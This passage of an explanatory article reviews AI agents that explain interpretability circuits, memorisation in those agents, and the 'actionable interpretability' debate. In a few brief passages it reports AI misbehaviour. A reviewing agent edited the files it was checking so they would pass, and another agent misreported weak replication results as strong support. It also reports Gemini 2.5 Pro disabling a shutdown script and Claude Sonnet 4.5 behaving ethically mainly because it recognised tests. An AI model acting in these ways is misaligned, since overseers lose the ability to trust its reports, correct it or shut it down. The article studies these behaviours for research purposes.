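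This would have been easy to miss, because Claude never mentioned during its analysis that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations avoided the original paper's terms. Its reproduction of the circuit was also imperfect, although it knew most of the answer. One clue was that the one-shot system described head 9 in layer 9 as following a "name mover" pattern.

A model can also guess an answer it does not remember. When the researchers asked about the circuit for objects in boxes, Claude said it did not know of one, but then outlined how such a circuit would have to work. It would link each object to its box, find the box in the question and retrieve the object. The published analysis found broadly the same process. The tasks in this literature are few and simple, so a model with enough background knowledge can guess well without running any experiments.

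### Was the agent using its results or its memory?

To find out, the researchers corrupted the experimental results on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. They shuffled each result at random, for example by reassigning the attention weights to the wrong tokens, and mixed the shuffled version with the real one:

(1 − α) · real result + α · shuffled result

The system receives the real results at α = 0 and only noise at α = 1. Both systems got much worse once α exceeded 0.7. If Claude were reciting the circuit from memory, the noise should hardly have mattered, so memory alone cannot explain their performance.

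Accuracy barely changed below α = 0.7, and the test cannot show why. Claude may have filled the gaps from memory, the real pattern may still have been visible, or both. Suppose a head gives 87% of its attention to the recipient. At α = 0.7, the real result still contributes about 26% on the recipient in every example. If the noise falls on different tokens each time, a careful reader could find the pattern by comparing examples. The researchers ran this test on only one task, so it does not measure how much guessing helped on the others.

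### Swapping heads instead of comparing labels

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a measure that needs no human explanations. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping them should hardly change the model's output. A good grouping should therefore put interchangeable heads together.

For each pair of heads, the researchers swapped the weights that produce queries and keys and, separately, the weights that produce the values and the head's output. After each swap, they compared the model's next-word probabilities with the original ones using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The distance between two heads is the average over the two swaps, measured on 40 examples.

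They then scored each grouping by its silhouette, a standard measure of how well separated groups are. For each head, let *a* be its average distance to the other heads in its own group and *b* its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. Its silhouette is

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

The score for a grouping is the average over all heads. It is close to 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and negative when heads tend to be closer to another group than to their own. The table gives the scores for random groups, the published groups and the average run of each AI system. The last column gives the Kendall rank correlation, across runs, between the silhouette score and agreement with the published groups. A value of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

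| Task | Random | Published | Agent | One-shot | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | 0.74 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.38 |

The published groups beat random ones on every task, which suggests that the silhouette score measures something real. But their best score is only 0.21, and on coloured objects they score barely above zero. The correlations are also uneven. On the Mary-and-John task, the silhouette score predicted agreement with the human grouping well in GPT-2 small but was useless in Pythia-160M. Because results varied a lot between runs, Haklay and her co-authors suggest using the score to choose the most coherent of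 several groupings.

They call the measure a proof of concept. It covers only attention heads and five of the six tasks. It excludes Greater-Than because all the published heads for that task belong to a single group, so there is no second group to compare them with. The measure also doesn't test whether a group's description is correct. Swapping two heads that have little influence on the output will change little even if they do different things, so weak heads may look more alike than they are.

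### What later work has found

Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 were released in August 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced them, so the accuracy results are weak evidence of what agents can do now. The problems with the test remain, and memorisation may be worse in newer models because their training data can include more of the published circuits.

One way to avoid memorisation is to test agents on circuits that nobody has written about. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested agents on 84 small transformers, each trained to follow a known program, so the role of every component is known in advance. They left out the collection's two Mary-and-John tasks because of the memorisation that Haklay and her co-authors had found. The best agents assigned 79% of components to the right one of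 five broad roles and correctly described 83% of the tasks.

The agents were better at forming hypotheses than at testing them. Those built on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always proposed a hypothesis that fitted their observations. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but only 52% of its code ran without errors, compared with 93% for Claude, whose tests were weaker. Without testing, the share of tasks described correctly fell from 83% to 69% for Gemini and from 75% to 65% for Claude. Haklay and colleagues, by contrast, had found no benefit from letting an agent run its own experiments. The two comparisons differ in design, but their one-shot system may have done well without experiments because the tasks were familiar.

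Khan and colleagues also found an example of final scores hiding how agents did the research. On 31 of the tasks, they compared their agent with Claude Code, a general coding agent that was free to choose its own method. Each described 77% of the tasks correctly. But Claude Code intervened on the model in only 15 cases, and in four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the model.

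But success on small artificial circuits may not carry over to real models. The same researchers tried their agent on a ten-component circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. With Claude, the agent explained eight components correctly and two partly. With Gemini, which had given the best explanations on the artificial circuits, it got seven of the ten wrong, often because it mistook signals that correlated with the answer for causes of it.

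Another approach is to check the research itself. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an agent that reviews interpretability research by rerunning the code. They published the paper a month before Haklay's preprint and thank her, among others, for discussions. On 30 projects by humans and AI agents, the reviewing agent agreed with human reviewers more than 80% of the time. It found 67 of the 87 problems they had found, plus 51 that they missed. When it could not run the code, agreement fell to about 45%. In one project, an AI agent tried to replicate the Mary-and-John circuit and reported that its results strongly supported the original hypothesis. But its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance, which means it scored the wrong name slightly higher than the right one. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent was relying on its memory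 of published work. In early runs, the reviewing agent sometimes edited the files it was checking so that they would pass.

Researchers can also use an auditing game, in which they train a hidden behaviour into a model and measure whether an interpretability tool helps an agent find it. The correct answer is then known, but no paper has described it. However, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results can depend heavily on how the behaviour was trained in. It is also unclear whether tools that find planted behaviours will find natural ones.

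Much of the other work on automated explanation concerns the features that sparse autoencoders extract, which usually have no published explanation to compare with. *DECODE* (2026) instead uses agreement between independent AI explanations. This can expose unstable explanations, but models with similar training may agree on the same mistake. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, by van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, tested four common automatic scores and found that they depend heavily on how the scoring is set up, so they are a poor basis for comparing results between papers.

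A firmer test is whether a feature does what the explanation predicts. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) gave newer agents a concept, such as Portuguese text, and had them find the best match among 131,072 features of a Google model. The best agents scored 93 out of 100 at finding features that respond to the right texts, compared with 99 for human experts. When the researchers amplified the chosen feature to see whether it pushed the model's writing towards the concept, the best agent scored 31 and the experts 58.

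The agents often designed good experiments and then misread the results. When looking for a feature for cats, Claude Opus 5 noticed that a promising candidate also responded to "copycat" and "catalytic converter", and rejected it. When looking for a feature for Portuguese, it tested the same sentence in Portuguese, Spanish and English, but then chose a feature that responded more strongly to the English version.

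## What do Haklay and her co-authors think interpretability should achieve?

Most of the tests described so far compare an explanation with the model or with somebody else's explanation. Haklay and a group of colleagues want researchers to check actionability as well, meaning the extent to which an insight about a model enables decisions or interventions outside interpretability research. They promoted the idea through a workshop in 2025 and a position paper in 2026. Around that time, Potts (2025) wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that the field was making fast technical progress but that its researchers were used to reactions ranging from scepticism to dismissal.

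### The workshop

The first Actionable Interpretability workshop took place on 19 July 2025 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Vancouver. Haklay organised it with Hadas Orgad, Anja Reusch, Marius Mosbach, Sarah Wiegreffe, Ian Tenney and Mor Geva. On her home page, she described its focus as "bridging the gap between insights and actions". In the call for papers, the organisers asked for practical applications, realistic tests and comparisons with simpler techniques such as prompting. They also invited contributors to question whether actionability should be a goal at all.

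The programme published by ICML listed four invited talks, four shorter talks on submitted papers, two poster sessions and a panel. One of the shorter talks was about detecting high-stakes conversations from a model's internal activity. Byron Wallace asked in his invited talk what, if anything, interpretability can do for healthcare. Eric Wong's invited talk, *Explanations for Experts via Guarantees and Domain Knowledge*, was about why experts in other fields had largely stayed away from interpretability. He blamed explanations that are hard to interpret and do not match how experts think.

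One attendee felt that the discussions still paid too little attention to such experts. *Is Interpretability for Control or for Science* (2025) gives the example of a medical model that rates asthma patients as unlikely to die of pneumonia. The rating reflects a correlation in the data, and seeing the danger of acting on it takes medical knowledge. The attendee also describes a panellist joking that people who saw no value in scientific understanding could "go add more GPUs". The audience applauded, but every panellist then admitted that the matter was more nuanced.

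*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) reports that for 21.8% of submissions to a workshop, at least one reviewer complained that the work was not actionable enough. That is a lot, since the workshop had specifically asked for actionable work. But one complaint was enough for a paper to count, so its other reviewers may not have agreed.

The Conference on Language Modeling accepted a second edition of the Workshop on Actionable Interpretability in May 2026. The same seven organisers scheduled it for 9 October in San Francisco (Workshop on Actionable Interpretability, 2026). By late June, the workshop's website listed Haklay as a member of technical staff at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and no longer as a doctoral student.

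### The definition of actionability

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* grew partly out of the first workshop. Eleven of the paper's twelve authors had organised the event, given an invited talk or sat on the panel. Orgad led the paper, and Haklay is one of nine co-authors credited with equal contributions. ICML accepted it as a position paper for its 2026 conference. The paper mainly argues that the field needs criteria for success more urgently than new methods.

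Orgad and colleagues call work actionable if its insights about an AI model guide actions towards goals outside interpretability. An action is a decision that people make in response to the insight and would not have made otherwise. This condition is demanding because it is often hard to know what developers would have done without the insight.

Actionability is a matter of degree and has two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely the researchers specify the action, from "could inform safety research" to full instructions with code. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action works. Orgad and colleagues describe three combinations:

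- **Low concreteness, low validation.** The Mary-and-John circuit belongs here. It gave later researchers a starting point but recommended no particular action.
- **High concreteness, low validation.** Some researchers propose inspecting what a scientific model has learned before trusting its predictions, but have not shown that this leads to better decisions.
- **High concreteness, high validation.** Model editing changes a model's weights to correct specific facts or behaviours, and researchers have tested the results. Another example is a study that extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

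They do not discuss low concreteness with high validation, presumably because nobody can test an action without first specifying it.

### Barriers and opportunities

Orgad and colleagues identify three kinds of barrier, the first of which is incentives. A paper can get published for a new method alone, while reviewers may dismiss an application as "merely engineering". An earlier study by Mosbach, Geva and others found that other researchers cite interpretability papers mostly for their ideas, and rarely as the reason for a change in training or model design.

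The research itself also has problems. Many studies use small models and simple tasks, and many examine the prediction of only a single token, whereas people use language models to write long texts. The paper cites Haklay's position-aware circuits as a step towards realistic inputs, because they handle prompts of different lengths. It also cites the MIB benchmark as progress on comparing methods.

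Finally, the methods are hard to use. They require expertise and usually access to a model's weights, which companies keep private for many of the most powerful models. The lack of access affects outside researchers much more than the companies' own staff.

The paper then names five areas where knowing why a model behaves as it does should be a particular advantage:

- **Failures that scaling does not fix.** Hallucinations, biases and vulnerability to adversarial inputs persist in larger models. Standard tests detect these failures but do not explain them.
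- **Alignment.** Developers need to verify that a model's goals match human goals.
- **Surgical interventions.** Developers could correct one behaviour without retraining the whole model.
- **Architecture design.** Understanding which design choices matter could replace some trial and error. For example, the discovery of attention heads that continue repeated patterns influenced the design of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer.
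- **Meaningful explanations.** A radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, and a map of important pixels does not show this.

Haklay's adviser, Belinkov, who is not an author of the paper, has made a similar case. In *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability*, Belinkov (2025) described removing personal information from a model by changing particular neurons. His group also isolated features related to making a virus and trained a model to avoid activating them. But he acknowledged that language models still make silly mistakes, such as saying that half a decade is 2.5 years, and that interpretability has not solved this problem.

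The paper's evidence is uneven. In one strong example, researchers estimated how each training example affected a robot's behaviour, removed the harmful ones, and got state-of-the-art results with 33% of the data. Another example is a system that matched GPT-4 at up to 98% lower cost by sending each question to a suitable model. But according to an appendix, this system used a separate scoring function and did not use interpretability directly.

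### The checklist

Orgad and colleagues end with a six-step checklist. Researchers should define a practical problem, identify who could act on the findings, propose specific actions, test those actions, use realistic models and data, and judge the results by practical criteria. The companion post, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026), gives an example of a good starting point. Researchers could ask why a model hallucinates on medical questions, rather than analyse attention patterns, and use the answer to reduce those errors.

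The most demanding criterion is that a method should beat standard alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning. Orgad and colleagues object to "grading on a curve", where researchers compare interpretability methods only with each other. For example, researchers who use sparse autoencoder features to make a model refuse harmful requests more reliably should check whether a well-written prompt or a little fine-tuning does better. On the AxBench benchmark, both often outperformed interpretability methods at steering a model's behaviour.

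Simple methods can also be enough to explain behaviour. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues studied why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down during a series of maths problems. They read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they clarified in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they did not need to examine its internal activity.

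Results should beat a baseline and also generalise to other settings, and an intervention should leave unrelated abilities intact. If an explanation is meant for people, it should improve their decisions, and testing this usually requires a study with human participants. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, cite a meta-analysis of experiments which found that adding explanations did not significantly improve the decisions people made with AI.

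### Safety

Orgad and colleagues write that alignment "cannot be fully established without interpretability", because alignment concerns what a model is optimising for. They doubt that anyone could credibly rule out deceptive abilities without understanding how a model makes decisions. They also doubt that anyone could find every hidden backdoor by testing a model's behaviour alone.

They offer little evidence for such a strong claim, but a case that Nanda and colleagues describe supports it. In Anthropic's tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers suppressed its internal signal for being tested, the rate rose to about 8%, which showed that the behavioural results alone had been misleading.

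This shows that interpretability can reveal a problem, which is easier than proving that there is none. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that verifying that a model has no dangerous mechanisms is largely an unsolved problem, even when its weights are public. They still want regulators to be able to use interpretability in safety audits, and they think it should make monitoring cheaper than blunt measures such as pausing deployment.

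These are joint positions. Haklay has published no individual views on AI risk or governance.

### Curiosity or practical goals?

David Bau, Haklay's frequent co-author, defends research that has no immediate use. He wrote *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) in response to Nanda's programme, but Orgad and colleagues also reply to him. Bau values practical work, such as detecting when a model's output differs from what the model represents internally. He considers it even more important to help people learn from AI. He also wants researchers to study what thinking is, even if the answer has no practical use. He compares them to Galileo, who had no practical reason to point his telescope at the sky but discovered the moons of Jupiter by doing so.

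Orgad and colleagues say they do not disagree. They want the field to track actionability, without requiring every paper to be actionable immediately. This answers the fear that they would abolish exploratory research. It does not fully address incentives, because they also want actionability to be a core criterion for evaluating research, and any criterion that reviewers apply will favour some papers over others.

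One of their own examples shows how hard it can be for a reviewer to measure a study's later influence. In 2021, Geva and others described some of a transformer's layers as a kind of memory. Orgad and colleagues put that study in the least actionable category, but it helped inspire the model-editing methods that they put in the most actionable one, including a method that Bau and Belinkov co-developed.

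Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind are stricter about exploration. They want researchers to choose a problem that matters for making artificial general intelligence go well, then measure progress on a "proxy task" that can be studied in today's models. They welcome curiosity-driven projects, but think that after a fixed period, often about two weeks, researchers should try to show that their insights help with such a task. The task can itself be about understanding a model, such as finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in it.

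This approach came partly from the team's disappointment with sparse autoencoders. The team spent much of 2024 on these tools, judging them largely by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activity. Later tests on practical tasks were more informative. They showed that the autoencoders were useful for discovering unexpected things but often did worse than simpler methods when researchers already knew what they were looking for. This experience supports Orgad and colleagues' demand for outside baselines. Nanda and colleagues also hold projects to a higher standard if they use very small models such as GPT-2 small, which Haklay used in much of her circuit research.

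The two groups disagree mainly about the goal. Nanda's team focuses on safety, and some other researchers consider safety the only worthwhile purpose of interpretability. They worry that insights that improve performance could also speed up the development of dangerous systems. Orgad and colleagues reply that the field should serve human users more broadly, through both safety and better performance. This reply does not address the worry, which applies directly to their hope of designing better architectures.

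Leo Gao (2025) proposes a different standard of success in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao wants the field to reward explanations that pass increasingly strict tests, even if the findings look no more impressive than earlier ones. By that standard, a more rigorous explanation of a known circuit would be progress whether or not anyone could act on it.

### Does decision theory already provide the framework?

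In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Jessica Hullman criticises both programmes for being too vague about what a concrete task is. Suppose an auditor has to use an explanation to decide whether a model was trained on toxic text. Unless the researchers specify what the auditor sees, how common toxic training is and how they score each decision, nobody can tell whether a poor result means the explanation failed or the task was unsuitable.

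Guo and colleagues show how to calculate how much there is to gain. Let *u*(*a*, *s*) be the score for taking action *a* when the truth is *s*, and let *x* be the information available about a case. Someone who knows only how common each possible truth is can score at most

*R*₀ = maxₐ E[*u*(*a*, *s*)]

where E is the average over cases. An ideal reasoner who also sees *x* scores

*R*ₓ = E[maxₐ E[*u*(*a*, *s*) | *x*]]

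The difference, *R*ₓ − *R*₀, is the most that better use of the information could add. For instance, if half the models had toxic training, guessing is right 50% of the time. If the ideal reasoner is right only 55% of the time, even a perfect explanation could add at most five percentage points. In an example about deciding on biopsies, Guo and colleagues put the possible gain at about 25% of the baseline score, so better explanations had room to help.

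They also prove that an explanation computed from a model's input and prediction gives the ideal reasoner no new information, though it can still help real people, who miss things. The proof does not cover questions about the model itself, such as whether it has a hidden goal, because the model's internal activity may contain information that its inputs and outputs do not.

Orgad and colleagues do not answer this objection. Their checklist includes a clear goal and a tested action, but not a scoring rule or an estimate of the best possible result. Researchers could add both without giving up the rest of the programme. This would work best for well-defined decisions like the auditor's. Listing all the possible actions and outcomes in advance is much harder when designing a new architecture.

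### Definitions before methods?

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, use "actionable" in another sense. They want a definition of interpretability that researchers can test and use to design models. They propose four conditions, which they call symmetries:

- A user can correctly predict the model's outputs.
- The model keeps only the information that the task requires.
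- Its concepts mean the same as the user's.
- It has a structure that the user can reason about.

The first condition for interpretability requires two methods to give the same answer. In one, a user translates the input into human terms and predicts the result. In the other, the user runs the model and translates its output. Checking this for every input is impractical, since there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible black-and-white images of just 10 by 10 pixels. The second condition therefore reduces the input to what matters for the task.

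Orgad and colleagues do not discuss this proposal, but it does not really conflict with theirs. A model could meet all four conditions without changing anyone's decision, and the robot researchers improved their training data without making the robot's behaviour predictable to a user.

The call for better foundations in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) is closer to the position paper. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 papers on explaining AI from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 77% presented new methods, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve, and only 11% included a user study. Yet 76% demonstrated or discussed a practical use. These figures are approximate, since the model's answers matched human answers in 88% of only 25 checks.

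Practitioners were more positive. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 of them, and about three-quarters said explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. But 44% did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and people who had found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond.

In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, Srinivas (2026) traces the argument to a 2023 workshop on practical uses of explainable AI, which attracted surprisingly few papers about applications. He hopes the field will eventually agree on a shared challenge like ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark that made progress in computer vision easy to measure.

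Orgad and colleagues also want clearer measures of success, and their criteria cover much of what Moshkovitz and colleagues ask for in evaluation and application. They say less about formal definitions, which Moshkovitz and colleagues argue will not emerge naturally from more work on methods. Deep learning could advance before its theory because better methods produced measurably better predictions, but research on explanations has no comparable measure of progress. The baselines that Orgad and colleagues demand could provide one for methods that change a model's behaviour, but not for explanations whose main purpose is understanding.
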